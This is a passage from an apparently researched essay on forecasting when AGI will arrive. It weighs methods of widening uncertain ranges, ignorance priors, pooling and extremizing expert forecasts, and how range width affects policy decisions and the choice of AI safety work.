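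As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, Davidson treats AI research as a series of trials, each of which might produce AGI. The chance of success per trial is unknown, and each failure lowers the estimate of it. In a simple version, the first trial has a 1 in 300 chance of success. After *n* failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is then *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 299). If AI research began in 1956 and each year is one trial, there have been about 70 failures, so the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6%.

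Davidson also considers other kinds of trial, such as a fixed amount of research or computation. The central estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, given that it had not arrived by the end of 2020. Davidson puts the chance by 2100 at about 20%.

If our forecaster gives this distribution a weight of 20% and her own a weight of 80%, her probability of AGI within ten years falls from 89% to about 72%. Her probability that AGI will not arrive this century becomes about one in six.

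### Mixing in other experts

The third procedure is to average her distribution with those of other experts. Suppose a colleague's median is 14 years, with a 90% range of 7 to 28, and the forecaster gives both distributions equal weight. The table compares the result with the other procedures. The third row assumes that Davidson's probabilities build up evenly between the published dates.

| Procedure | Median | 90% range | Within 2 years | Within 10 years | After more than 20 years |
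|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 years | 3 to 12 years | 0.5% | 89% | 0.2% |
| Multiply the width by 2.4 | 6 years | 1.1 to 33 years | 14% | 69% | 12% |
| 20% weight on Davidson | 6.8 years | 3.1 years to after 2100 | 0.6% | 72% | 19% |
| 50% weight on the colleague | 9.2 years | 3.5 to 24 years | 0.2% | 55% | 10% |

All three procedures make the range much wider, but only the correction factor allows for a surprise in the next two years. Mixing in the colleague's forecast lowers the chance of one. A forecaster who expects AGI sooner than most people do will mainly add late dates when she mixes in other views, so mixing will not help if she worries that progress will be faster than she expects.

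In a reply to Forethought's essay on LessWrong, Greenblatt agrees that timelines should be broad, but mainly argues that most people should focus on short ones, where he thinks their work has more leverage. He gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Deferring to other experts makes his distribution only "a bit wider", with a slightly later median. He usually publishes something closer to the view he held before deferring, to avoid "deference cascades".

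Such a cascade would begin if experts who expected AGI in 2030, 2040 and 2050 averaged their views and then each announced 2040. Readers would see three experts agreeing on a date that only one of them had reached independently. The experts' forecasts would also differ less, so readers could no longer tell from the disagreement that the original ranges were too narrow. To prevent this, experts could publish one forecast before they take account of other people's views and another after.

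Mixing in a respected forecast can also import its bias. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, complains that Open Philanthropy treated a median of about 30 years as the sensible view in 2020, and that people who expected AGI sooner had to argue against it to get funding. In the replies, someone who knew the foundation's work agrees that its median was roughly 30 years, but does not think this made much difference to its technical grants. Nobody can score the 30-year median yet, but Ajeya Cotra, whose model it came from, moved her own median ten years earlier within two years. Anyone who expected AGI sooner and had widened their forecast by mixing in her 2020 distribution would have shifted it later, the opposite of her own revision.

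Another commenter on Ord's essay objects that it needs three distributions, one for each of its examples of transformative AI: AI that could take over the world, AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. The commenter thinks the first could plausibly come years after the other two. A second commenter replies that AI capable of the other two would speed up conceptual AI research at least a hundredfold, so ten years of human thinking would take about five weeks and far more powerful AI would soon follow.

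If the first commenter is right, part of the width of Ord's range comes from vagueness about the event rather than uncertainty about its date. Forecasters can fix that by giving a separate range for each event, whereas widening a single range would hide the problem.

### Which way does widening move a forecast?

When a forecaster widens her distribution around a fixed median, she raises her probability of AGI by any date before the median and lowers it for any date after. A more humble forecaster would therefore not necessarily expect AGI later, though people often assume she would. For our forecaster, the chance of AGI within ten years fell from 89% to 69%. If her median had been 40 years, with a 90% range of 20 to 80, the same correction would have raised that chance from about 0.05% to 9%.

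The same advice can therefore push two audiences in opposite directions. Ord told Wiblin that some of his friends and colleagues are overconfident about early dates, but that governments make the bigger mistake of giving early dates too little probability. If both groups widened their ranges, the first group would become less sure of AGI this decade and governments would take it more seriously.

Sometimes a forecaster has reason to think her estimates are biased in one direction. If she can defend a correction, she should move her median rather than stretch both ends of her range. Yudkowsky makes two such corrections in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue he published in 2021. He argues that Cotra's estimate of the computation AGI would need was predictably too high, because researchers keep looking for methods that need less computation than the known ones. But he also moves his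 own dates a little later, because events have tended to take longer than he expected.

Correcting an overconfident probability of catastrophe can also raise or lower it, because the correction pulls it towards 50%. One way to do this is to take the square root of the odds. A risk of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, and the square root is about 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. The same method raises 0.1% to about 3% and lowers 90% to 75%.

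But the "middle" is 50% only because this method divides the future into two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe. The method turns a 20% risk into 33%, so even people already worried about AI would have to become more worried. The survey of AI conference authors divided the long-run future into five outcomes. If ignorance meant giving each an equal chance, the middle would be 20%, and a forecaster who gave the worst outcome 20% would not have to change her answer.

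### Is there a neutral forecast to fall back on?

The best-known argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is about the same problem with dates. A character called Humbali tells Yudkowsky that, because he might be wrong, he should move towards Cotra's forecast, which has a median of 2050 and higher entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A forecast spread evenly over *N* years has an entropy of log₂ *N* bits, which is 5 bits for 32 years and 10 for 1,024. Because a forecaster can always add more years, entropy has no upper limit and there is no maximally humble forecast.

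Yudkowsky replies that Humbali's argument proves too much. People have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so a very ignorant forecaster might give a median 50,000 years from now. Her distribution would have far more entropy than Cotra's, but she would also be about 99% sure that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years. Humbali admits that this would be overconfident, but says a median of about 30 years is as uncertain as anyone could realistically be, because a later one would amount to a claim that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years. However, a 30-year median is also a claim about AGI and needs evidence too.

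Humbali finally asks Yudkowsky to move towards the views of people Humbali considers credible. Yudkowsky asks why he should not defer to the average person instead. He could defer to many different groups, and they expect AGI at different times.

An ignorance prior, a distribution meant to represent knowing nothing, is hard to choose because it depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. Suppose she knows only that AGI will take between 1 and 100 years. She could give every year the same probability, or give every tenfold increase in the waiting time the same probability. Both seem to assume nothing, but the chance that AGI arrives within ten years is 9% under the first method and 50% under the second.

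*Counting arguments in AI safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to make a similar point about arguments for AI catastrophe. In the paradox, the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is a half, a third or a quarter, depending on the method used to draw the chord. "Random" therefore has no definite meaning until we know the process that picks the chord, and nobody knows the equivalent process for AGI.

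Davidson's method has to divide up the possibilities too. In the simple version above, each year was one trial, and the chance of AGI within ten years was 2.6%. If each trial is instead a fixed amount of research, and the next ten years contain as much research as the last 70, there will be 70 further trials rather than ten, and the chance rises to 70 ÷ 439, or 16%. Davidson reports that other plausible choices give from 1% to 18% by 2036. One reader of the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's explanation, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, calls the method "useless", arguing that nobody can say what a "first trial" of AGI is, let alone give its probability.

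That goes too far. All of Davidson's figures are well below our forecaster's 89%, so she should be able to name the evidence that raised her estimate. She could cite what AI has done since 2021, which Davidson's forecast leaves out. An ignorance prior is more useful as a starting point for this check than as something to average in at the end, because averaging discards part of the evidence she has collected since. Keeping some weight on the prior makes sense only if she thinks her evidence may be irrelevant to AGI, and the weight should be her probability that it is.

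### How large should the correction be?

The factor of 2.4 came from an invented forecaster. The table applies the same formula to real groups whose hit rates earlier sections described.

| Forecasters | Stated confidence | Hit rate | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of Alpert and Raiffa's student groups, before feedback | 98% | 61% | 2.7 |
| The same groups, after feedback on ten questions | 98% | 77% | 1.9 |
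| Experts answering percentage questions in their own field (McKenzie and colleagues) | 90% | 44% | 2.8 |
| AI Digest respondents forecasting 2025 | 80% | 77% | 1.1 |

Widening factors from almanac-style questions clearly do not transfer to forecasts of AI one year ahead. If the AI Digest respondents had made their 80% ranges 2.4 times as wide, the ranges would have contained nearly every answer. The long-run hit rate of their original ranges could be anywhere from about 67% to 87%. The corresponding factor is 1.3 at the low end and 0.85 at the high end, so they may even have needed slightly narrower ranges.

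Most forecasts put AGI more than a year away, though, and calibration seems to get worse at longer range. When the Philadelphia Fed's economists forecast one to two years ahead, their typical errors were 1.4 to 2 times as large as they had allowed for. They are a better comparison than students answering trivia questions because they were professionals forecasting their own subject. Widening the range by a factor of 1.4 to 2 is a reasonable first guess for someone with a narrow AGI forecast and no track record, but nobody has measured such a factor for forecasts of ten years or more.

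Applying the same factor to everyone would also make the ranges too wide for forecasters who have already allowed for their ignorance. Kokotajlo's 80% interval from March ran from about 1 to 25 years, with a median of 4. Multiplying its width by 2.4 on a logarithmic scale would make it run from seven weeks to 350 years. Ord's interval of 3 to 100 years would become five months to 2,100 years. Neither forecaster has given any sign of needing such a correction.

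Kokotajlo's August forecast for an Automated Coder is a better candidate for widening. Its 80% interval ran from 5 to 44 months, with a median of 15. A factor of 1.4 would widen it to between 3 and 68 months, moving the late end from April 2030 to April 2032. A factor of 2.4 would move the late end to 2043, still earlier than the 2050 and 2070 that his colleagues Halstead and Lifland gave using the same model.

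Widening a range cannot correct a biased median either, although it can hide the bias. In July 2025 the Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis had a median of April 2044, and the proof came in November 2026, at about the 9th percentile. Making the range 2.4 times as wide would have put the proof at about the 29th percentile, well inside the 80% interval, but it would also have moved the late end of that interval from about 2145 to about 3700. Forecasters already had some evidence about the direction of their errors, because earlier forecasts of AI's mathematical ability had mostly been too low. Moving the median to 2035 and keeping the same proportional width would have put the proof at about the 16th percentile and moved the late end earlier, to about 2085.

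## What information is lost when every range is widened?

A range from next year to the year 3000 would very probably contain the date of AGI but would not help anyone make plans. Gneiting and colleagues therefore tell forecasters to maximize sharpness subject to calibration. This means a forecaster should make her ranges as narrow as she can while they still contain the truth as often as she claims.

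A simulation of 10,000 forecasts of a quantity like temperature shows why calibration is not enough. Each day has a different mean, and the outcome varies randomly around it. One forecaster knows the day's mean. The other knows only the long-run distribution, so she gives the same forecast every day.

| Forecaster | Hit rate of 90% ranges | Average width | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the day's mean | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
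| Knows only the long-run distribution | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability density the forecaster gave to the outcome, so lower is better. Both forecasters are calibrated, so checking only their hit rates would not reveal which one knew more.

Suppose the first forecaster, worried about overprecision, widens her ranges to 4.65 without moving their centres. Her hit rate rises to 98%, and her expected score gets worse by about 0.10, less than a third of the gap between the two forecasters. The second forecaster does badly mainly because she ignores the day's conditions, not because her ranges are wide. Widening a range around a well-informed median therefore loses much less than replacing the forecast with "nobody knows".

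### Narrow misses and vague hits

*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes an experiment in which people were told that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987, then asked whether "140–150" or "50–300" was the better estimate. Although only the second range contained the true number, 90% chose the first. People were willing to accept a small error in return for a more informative answer.

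Yaniv and Foster then asked 43 people to give 95% ranges for 42 general-knowledge questions, and only 43% of the ranges contained the truth. For each person, they calculated how many times wider the ranges would have to be to contain the truth 95% of the time. The smallest factor was 5 and the median was 17. If someone guesses that the US population is between 200 and 260 million, a factor of 5 widens the range to between 80 and 380 million, and a factor of 17 makes it start below zero.

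If the errors had followed a bell curve, a factor of about 3.5 would have been enough. The actual factor was much larger because a few guesses were wildly wrong. A 95% hit rate on 42 questions allows only two misses, so the factor depends on each person's third-worst answer. Most of the other ranges needed far less widening.

The original ranges were also more useful than you would expect from their hit rate. People tended to give wider ranges when they were further from the truth. The average correlation between width and error was 0.76 on a logarithmic scale. The typical error was about equal to the width of the range, so a reader could take a ten-year range to mean that its midpoint might be off by about ten years.

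If every range is widened by the same factor, no information is lost, because a reader who knows the factor can divide by it to recover the original widths. She cannot recover them if forecasters widen their ranges by different amounts without saying so. If they all give the same vague range, she cannot recover anything about the originals. Forecasters who widen a range should therefore publish the original too.

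### What does the wrong width cost?

The logarithmic score lets us compare the cost of being too wide with the cost of being too narrow. Suppose a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, but she states a standard deviation of *k*σ. If her error is *e*, her score is ln(*k*σ√(2π)) + *e*²/(2*k*²σ²). The average of *e*² is σ², so the second term averages 1/(2*k*²). Subtracting the expected score for the right width leaves

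expected loss = ln *k* + (1/*k*² − 1)/2

The table gives this loss for two of the correction factors discussed earlier, 1.4 and 2.44. The last column uses the interval score, which is the width of the range plus a penalty for misses.

| Stated width | Hit rate of 80% ranges | Loss in log score | Increase in interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.44 times too wide | 99.8% | 0.48 | 78% |
| 1.4 times too wide | 93% | 0.09 | 10% |
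| Right | 80% | 0 | 0% |
| 1.4 times too narrow | 64% | 0.14 | 8% |
| 2.44 times too narrow | 40% | 1.59 | 38% |

Under the logarithmic score, a range that is 2.44 times too wide loses 0.48 relative to a calibrated forecast, which means the calibrated forecast would typically have given the outcome 1.6 times as much probability density. A range that is 2.44 times too narrow loses 1.59, more than three times as much, and the calibrated forecast would typically have given the outcome 4.9 times as much density.

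A forecaster who is unsure about her calibration can use this asymmetry to decide how much to widen her ranges. Suppose they are either the right width or 2.44 times too narrow. Widening them by the full factor is better than leaving them alone if she thinks there is more than about a 23% chance that they are too narrow. A smaller correction can be better than either. If she thinks the chance is 20%, the best single factor is about 1.4, which cuts her expected loss to 0.17, from 0.32 with no widening.

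The interval score reverses the comparison, penalizing a range that is 2.44 times too wide about twice as much as one that is 2.44 times too narrow. The logarithmic score's penalty grows with the square of the size of the miss, while the interval score's penalty grows only in proportion to it. Making a range too wide is therefore the smaller mistake only if large misses are much worse than small ones.

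The benefit of widening also depends on who is forecasting. When McKenzie and colleagues quizzed experts on their own field, the experts' 90% ranges contained the right answer 44% of the time. If their errors followed a bell curve, widening the ranges by a factor of 2.44 would have improved their expected logarithmic score by about 2.4. The AI Digest respondents' 80% ranges for 2025 contained the right answer 77% of the time. Under the same bell-curve assumption, their expected score was already within 0.01 of what the ideal width would have given, and widening by 2.44 would have lowered it by about 0.42.

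### Rounding in a forecasting tournament

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used a geopolitical forecasting tournament to measure how much accuracy people lose by being vague about probabilities. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date. The researchers sorted the forecasts into categories, replaced each one with the midpoint of its category, and recalculated the Brier scores. With two categories, for example, every forecast below 50% became 25%.

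The table shows the median increase in the Brier score across questions. Superforecasters here are the top 2% of performers each year.

| Categories | Untrained individuals | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10% | 22% | 142% |
| Three | 4% | 7% | 55% |
| Seven of equal size | 0.2% | 1.2% | 10% |
| Seven used by US intelligence since 2015 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

Rounding forecasts into broad categories hurt the best forecasters' accuracy the most, partly because their scores were so close to zero. If a superforecaster gives 2% to an event that does not happen, her penalty is 0.0004. With only two equal categories, her 2% is rounded to 25%, the midpoint of the lower one, and her penalty rises to 0.0625. On average, superforecasters could usefully distinguish about 11 levels of probability.

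Rounding differs from widening, but both can pull confident forecasts towards 50%. Across all forecasters, rounding every forecast below about 14% to the midpoint of that range improved the median Brier score by 0.5% but made the average score 3.4% worse. For superforecasters, the same rounding made the median score 32% worse. A rule that makes everyone's forecasts less extreme can therefore help typical forecasters slightly while hurting the best ones much more.

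Losing precision matters for catastrophe estimates, which are often very small. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman noted that precision improved accuracy especially for very rare events. A category from 0 to 14% would also group the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for the probability of extinction from AI with the experts' 3%.

It is unclear whether the results apply to AI questions decades away. The average forecast in the tournament looked only 76 days ahead. Precision helped at every horizon Friedman and colleagues could test, but they say their data cannot describe forecasts that look several years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues scored 25-year forecasts, which are closer to the horizon of those AI questions. In their study, nuclear specialists gave much higher probabilities to the countries that became declared nuclear powers, and two or three categories would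 have kept most of that distinction. The specialists answered in steps of ten points, so the study could not test finer distinctions.

For an AI question about 2050, there is some reason to think the difference between estimates of 10% and 70% is informative, but no direct evidence on whether the difference between 10% and 12% is. This lack of evidence doesn't justify rounding 12% to 10%, because the true probability is no more likely to be a round number than any other.

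### Averages are already wide

The case for widening is weaker when someone will average the forecasts. Hora proved in 2004 that averaging two different calibrated distributions never produces a calibrated one. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the result to any number of forecasts and showed that the average is always too spread out.

Pooling calibrated forecasts overstates the variance when their means differ. Let *W* be the forecasters' average stated variance and *B* the variance between their means, so the pooled variance is *W* + *B*. If the forecasters are calibrated, their squared errors average *W*, and the squared error of the group's mean averages *W* − *B*, as in the earlier example of two experts. The pooled variance is therefore too large by 2*B*. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives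 an example with three forecasters in which the pooled variance averages about 4.17 but the squared error of the group's mean averages 2.83.

Pooling can still improve calibration when the individual forecasts are too narrow, as the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) points out. Disagreement among the forecasters widens the pooled forecast, which makes up for the uncertainty they left out.

If LEAP's pooled forecasts already have the right width, correcting each expert's range before pooling would make the pooled variance about twice what it should be. On a scale where the pooled variance is 100, the experts' stated uncertainty (*W*) is 49 and their disagreement (*B*) is 51. The pool has the right width if the squared error of the group's mean is also 100, which makes the experts' own squared errors average 151. That is about three times the variance they stated, so their individual ranges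 would be about 1.75 times too narrow. Correcting every range would raise the pooled variance to 151 + 51, or 202.

The individual ranges and the pooled range can't both have the right width unless the experts agree. An expert should widen her own range if people will use it alone, but the organizer of a panel should pool the original answers and then adjust the result. Gneiting and Ranjan show that an average of forecasts is at least as dispersed as its least dispersed component, so if every expert has widened too far, reweighting the forecasts afterwards can't bring the average back to the right width.

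The same problem affects probabilities. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each moves to 70% after finding a separate piece of evidence. Their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces of evidence should multiply the odds, which gives (7 ÷ 3) × (7 ÷ 3), or about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%. Organizers therefore often push a crowd's average towards 0% or 100%, which is called extremizing. Friedman and colleagues note that the team that won their tournament gave more weight to forecasters with better records and then extremized the result.

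If both forecasters had first widened their estimates by taking the square root of their odds, each would have said 60%. Their average would also have been 60%, even further below the 84% that their evidence supports.

Extremizing works less well when forecasters rely on the same evidence. If two forecasters both reached 70% by reading the same analysis, their combined estimate should also be 70%. AI forecasters read many of the same reports and use many of the same METR measurements, so an organizer should push their average away from 50% by less, if at all. But this overlap is not a reason for each forecaster to move towards 50% before the organizer averages their estimates.

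### When forecasters become hard to tell apart

Widening also makes it harder to learn who was right. The forecaster from the earlier examples and her colleague had median AGI forecasts of 6 and 14 years. If both widen their ranges by a factor of 2.44 on a logarithmic scale, their forecasts change as follows.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Evidence if AGI has not arrived in 10 years |
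|---|---|---|---|
| Original 90% range | 3 to 12 years | 7 to 28 years | |
| Original chance within 10 years | 89% | 21% | 7 to 1 for the second |
| Widened 90% range | 1.1 to 33 years | 2.6 to 76 years | |
| Widened chance within 10 years | 69% | 37% | 2 to 1 for the second |

Before widening, the two ranges overlapped for only five years, so most dates would have counted against at least one forecaster. After widening, both ranges include any date from about 3 to 33 years away. About three independent outcomes, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, would provide as much evidence as one at 7 to 1, but AGI's arrival will provide only one outcome.

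Losing this information is worthwhile if the original ranges were much too narrow, because the 7 to 1 ratio would then have exaggerated how much could be learned from the outcome. If the ranges were calibrated, widening them discards real evidence.

Probabilities lose information in the same way. The middle half of LEAP's experts gave probabilities from 30% to 81% that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. If everyone moved their forecasts towards 50% by taking the square root of their odds, these would become 40% and 67%. If AI then did solve or help to solve one by 2040, that result would favour the higher forecast by only 1.7 to 1, rather than 2.7 to 1. Someone choosing which experts to consult about AI's next steps in mathematics would have less evidence to use.

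### Widening only some of the ranges

A forecaster can lose less information by widening only the ranges that are too narrow. Suppose half of her questions are easy and half are hard. Her 80% ranges are the right width on the easy questions but should be 2.44 times as wide on the hard ones.

| Correction | Hit rate, easy questions | Hit rate, hard questions | Overall hit rate | Average loss in log score |
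|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0.79 |
| Widen every range by 1.7 | 97% | 63% | 80% | 0.19 |
| Widen only the hard ranges, by 2.44 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The uniform correction removes about three-quarters of the loss. It also brings her overall hit rate to exactly 80%, which makes her look calibrated even though her ranges are too wide on every easy question and too narrow on every hard one. She could discover this only by scoring the easy and hard questions separately.

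She also has to know in advance which questions are hard. A long, steady trend is one reason to give a tighter range, but the trend may change. By November 2026, for example, METR's time horizons were doubling almost twice as fast as they had historically. So she should base her range partly on how much similar trends have changed, not only on how closely the data fit a line.

An AGI forecast contains both kinds of question. Suppose a forecaster's 80% ranges are 15 to 30 months until AI can complete month-long software tasks, and another 1 to 20 years until AGI. The first range extends a trend she can measure, while the second depends on what else AGI requires, which nobody has observed. If the two periods are independent and lognormal, her 80% range for AGI is about 2.8 to 22 years from now.

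Suppose she widens only the first range by a factor of 2.44, to between 9 and 49 months. Her range for AGI barely changes, to about 2.7 to 22 years, because nearly all of its width comes from the second wait. But her forecast about software tasks becomes much harder to prove wrong. She would do better to publish the two ranges separately and widen only the second, if either. Readers could then check the first within three years, though they might have to wait decades to check the second.

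### Reporting how much an estimate might change

Forecasters often round their estimates or make them vague because they do not want to seem more certain than they are. Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, suggests giving the precise estimate along with its resilience, measured by how much the forecaster expects it to change. For example, a forecaster could put the risk of a great-power war this century at 37% and add that an hour's thought would probably move her estimate up or down by a factor of two.

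Reporting resilience is particularly useful for probabilities of AI catastrophe, because a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose two people both say 10%. One has studied the subject for years and expects her estimate to be between 8 and 12% after another month of work. The other has barely thought about it and expects to end up between 2 and 30% after the same month. Rounding both answers to "unlikely" or moving both towards 50% would hide this difference. Reporting resilience also gives a range like "5 to 20%" a clear meaning, if the forecaster says she expects her estimate to fall in that range after a stated amount of further work.

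Statements about resilience are also much quicker to check than forecasts of AGI or extinction. If a forecaster says that a month of study would typically move her estimate by five percentage points, she can study for a month and see how far it moves. If she makes many such predictions and her estimates usually move by 15 points, she has been overconfident about how settled her views were.

But an estimate can be resilient because the forecaster is stubborn. In Rosenberg and colleagues' adversarial collaboration on AI risk, neither group's median moved much in eight weeks of argument, and the medians still differed by a factor of more than 150 at the end.

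## Does the width of a range change what one should do?

A scoring rule penalizes a range for having the wrong width, regardless of how the range is used. For someone who has to act, the width matters only if it changes which option is best. The forecaster from the earlier examples has a median of 6 years for AGI. Her original 90% range was 3 to 12 years, and her widened one was 1.1 to 33. Suppose a government trusts her median but is unsure which range to use, and has three decisions to make.

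The government can spend $1 billion on a temporary safeguard that would prevent $10 billion of damage if AGI arrived within two years, after which a permanent system will be ready. It can spend $1 billion on a five-year research programme whose results will be worth $3 billion if AGI has not arrived by the end, and nothing otherwise. It can also impose a rule that costs $0.1 billion a year and would prevent $2 billion of damage if AGI arrived that year. It can introduce or drop the rule every year.

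| Decision | Cost | Chance it pays off: narrow range | Chance it pays off: wide range | Expected benefit: narrow range | Expected benefit: wide range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | $1 billion | 0.5% | 14% | $0.05 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Research programme | $1 billion | 67% | 57% | $2.0 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Rule, this year | $0.1 billion | 0.001% | 4% | Almost nothing | $0.08 billion |
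| Rule, next year, if AGI has not arrived | $0.1 billion | 0.5% | 11% | $0.01 billion | $0.2 billion |

The width of the range determines whether the government should buy the safeguard. The safeguard costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent, so it is worth buying if the chance of AGI within two years is above 10%, and only one of the two ranges puts the chance that high. At the same cost, the government should buy the safeguard on either forecast if it would prevent $1 trillion of damage, and reject it on either if it would prevent only $5 billion.

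The research programme is worthwhile on both forecasts. Five years is close to the median, where widening a range changes the probabilities least. Width matters much more for a 12-year programme, which has a 5% chance of finishing before AGI on the narrow forecast and 25% on the wide one. To justify a cost of $1 billion, its results would have to be worth $20 billion on the narrow forecast but only $4 billion on the wide one.

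The rule is not worth its cost this year under either forecast, but next year it will be under the wide one. The government can therefore put off choosing between the ranges for a year, and by then it will know more about AI progress. Waiting works only if the government can introduce the rule quickly. If officials need two years to write it, they have to decide now, as with the safeguard.

### Convenient dates and waiting

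Ord worries that politicians who hear "we don't know" will feel free to assume whichever date suits them. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he compares them to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because the experts also think it may not erupt. A minister who planned only for the forecaster's median of six years to AGI would make the same mistake by rejecting the safeguard without asking how likely AGI is within the next two years.

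People who work on AI safety can make this mistake too. *Don't treat probabilities less than 0.5 as if they're 0* gives the examples of someone who expects AI to improve gradually and so makes almost no plans for a sudden acceleration, and someone who expects AI to solve the problem of aligning later systems and so has no backup plan.

Ord also warns that waiting for the uncertainty to clear is itself a choice. He thinks the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is almost here, when governments will have time only for crude, hurried responses. Waiting can still be right, as it was for the rule in the table, but only after someone has compared the downsides of acting now with the risk of not acting.

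In the interview with Wiblin, Ord adds that the mayor should prepare for more than one date. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, which would leave no time to build anything. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, so that it makes use of the extra years if the eruption comes later.

### Slow projects and early arrival

Ord thinks people working on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, training students or rising to a senior post in government. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people had joined by 2026. Another book about AI risk would keep 80% of its expected value, because a book takes about five years to have an effect and he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving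 in that time. He once thought it was too late to write one.

That 80% is due more to Ord's median of 2038 than to the width of his range. For the forecaster with a median of 6 years, the book would keep 67% of its value under the narrow range and 57% under the wide one. But even a large discount may not change the decision. Ord told Wiblin that a five-year project could lose half its value to early AI and still be the best choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternatives.

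Ord thinks some people should specialize in early arrival and others in late arrival, so that the community covers both without each person having to prepare for every date. He wants governments to put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. He suspects that AI safety professionals already do this and may have gone too far.

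Greenblatt replied that most of them should still concentrate on early arrival, where their work has more leverage. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two common reasons for this view: fewer people are preparing for early arrival, and the risk of an AI takeover is higher if AGI comes soon. Greenblatt adds that it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles the present one. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AGI comes later, more so than work aimed at late arrival would if AGI came early.

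Forethought partly agrees, since a research community formed to deal with early AGI could move on to other problems. But some slow work loses value if people put it off. If AGI arrives later, people also have time to recruit researchers, raise money and understand the problem better. Forethought concludes that the answer depends on what someone can offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably have the most leverage if AGI comes soon. Funders may have more leverage if it comes around 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years.

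*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, a version of the same note, includes rough estimates from its two authors. One thinks a future without an AI takeover would be worth 29% more if AI research became fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, and the other thinks 54% more. A person would then have to reduce the risk of takeover by 29% or 54% more in the 2027 scenario than in the 2035 one to have equal leverage. The authors say many of the inputs are guesses.

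These figures leave out how likely each scenario is, which depends heavily on the width of the range. On our forecaster's narrow range, AGI is about 120 times as likely to arrive in five to ten years as within two, compared with only 1.8 times on the wide range. If the figures apply to those two periods, someone deciding to work on the early one would have to reduce risk there by about 160 to 190 times as much as in the later one on the narrow forecast, but only by 2.4 to 2.8 times as much on the wide one. An experienced researcher could plausibly have a threefold advantage but not a 160-fold one, so people with this median need a wide range to justify focusing on the next two years.

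### "Nobody knows, so it will be fine"

Some people take uncertainty as a reason not to worry. Scott Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, just as nobody could foresee those of fire or the printing press, and that society should go ahead with AI. He called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility", like every other future anyone might imagine.

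Alexander imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was about to happen, but that would not make the ship safe. Past frequencies do not settle how risky AI is, because they depend on what AI is compared to. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. Listing a hundred things the aliens might do and giving each a 1% chance does not help either, because anyone could make the danger look smaller by adding harmless possibilities to the list.

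Cowen has a good point that people who think about AI risk for a long time may become too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to picture than the many adjustments that would keep a society going. That is a reason to lower an estimate, but it doesn't determine by how much. Alexander asks whether "distant" means 1%, 5 to 10%, or his own 33%. The answer determines whether to buy a safeguard that breaks even at a 10% risk.

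The opposite error is to treat ignorance as evidence of danger. Alexander writes that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. His example is a nonsense sentence, and he does not apply the rule to AI. Someone who did would have to give 50% each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will rule over people forever" and "AI will make everyone rich". These outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to 150%.

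Ignorance can also lead indirectly to an alarming estimate. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examines a model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and an AI catastrophe. He argues that someone with no view about the layers should give a higher probability of doom than she might first think. But as with ignorance priors for dates, her answer depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If four independent layers each have a 50% chance of failing, all four fail about 6% of the time. If she instead treats two of them as a single layer with a 50% chance of failing, the risk doubles without any new information about AI.

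A more modest argument from uncertainty is easier to defend. *The basic argument for AI safety* holds that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter replies that the chance in any given decade is far below 1%, and that only evidence could raise it. The commenter is right that ignorance alone does not justify 1%, but it does not justify a far smaller figure either. Moreover, by late 2026, forecasters who expected superintelligence early were relying mainly on measurements of how fast AI was improving.

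### Scenarios and triggers

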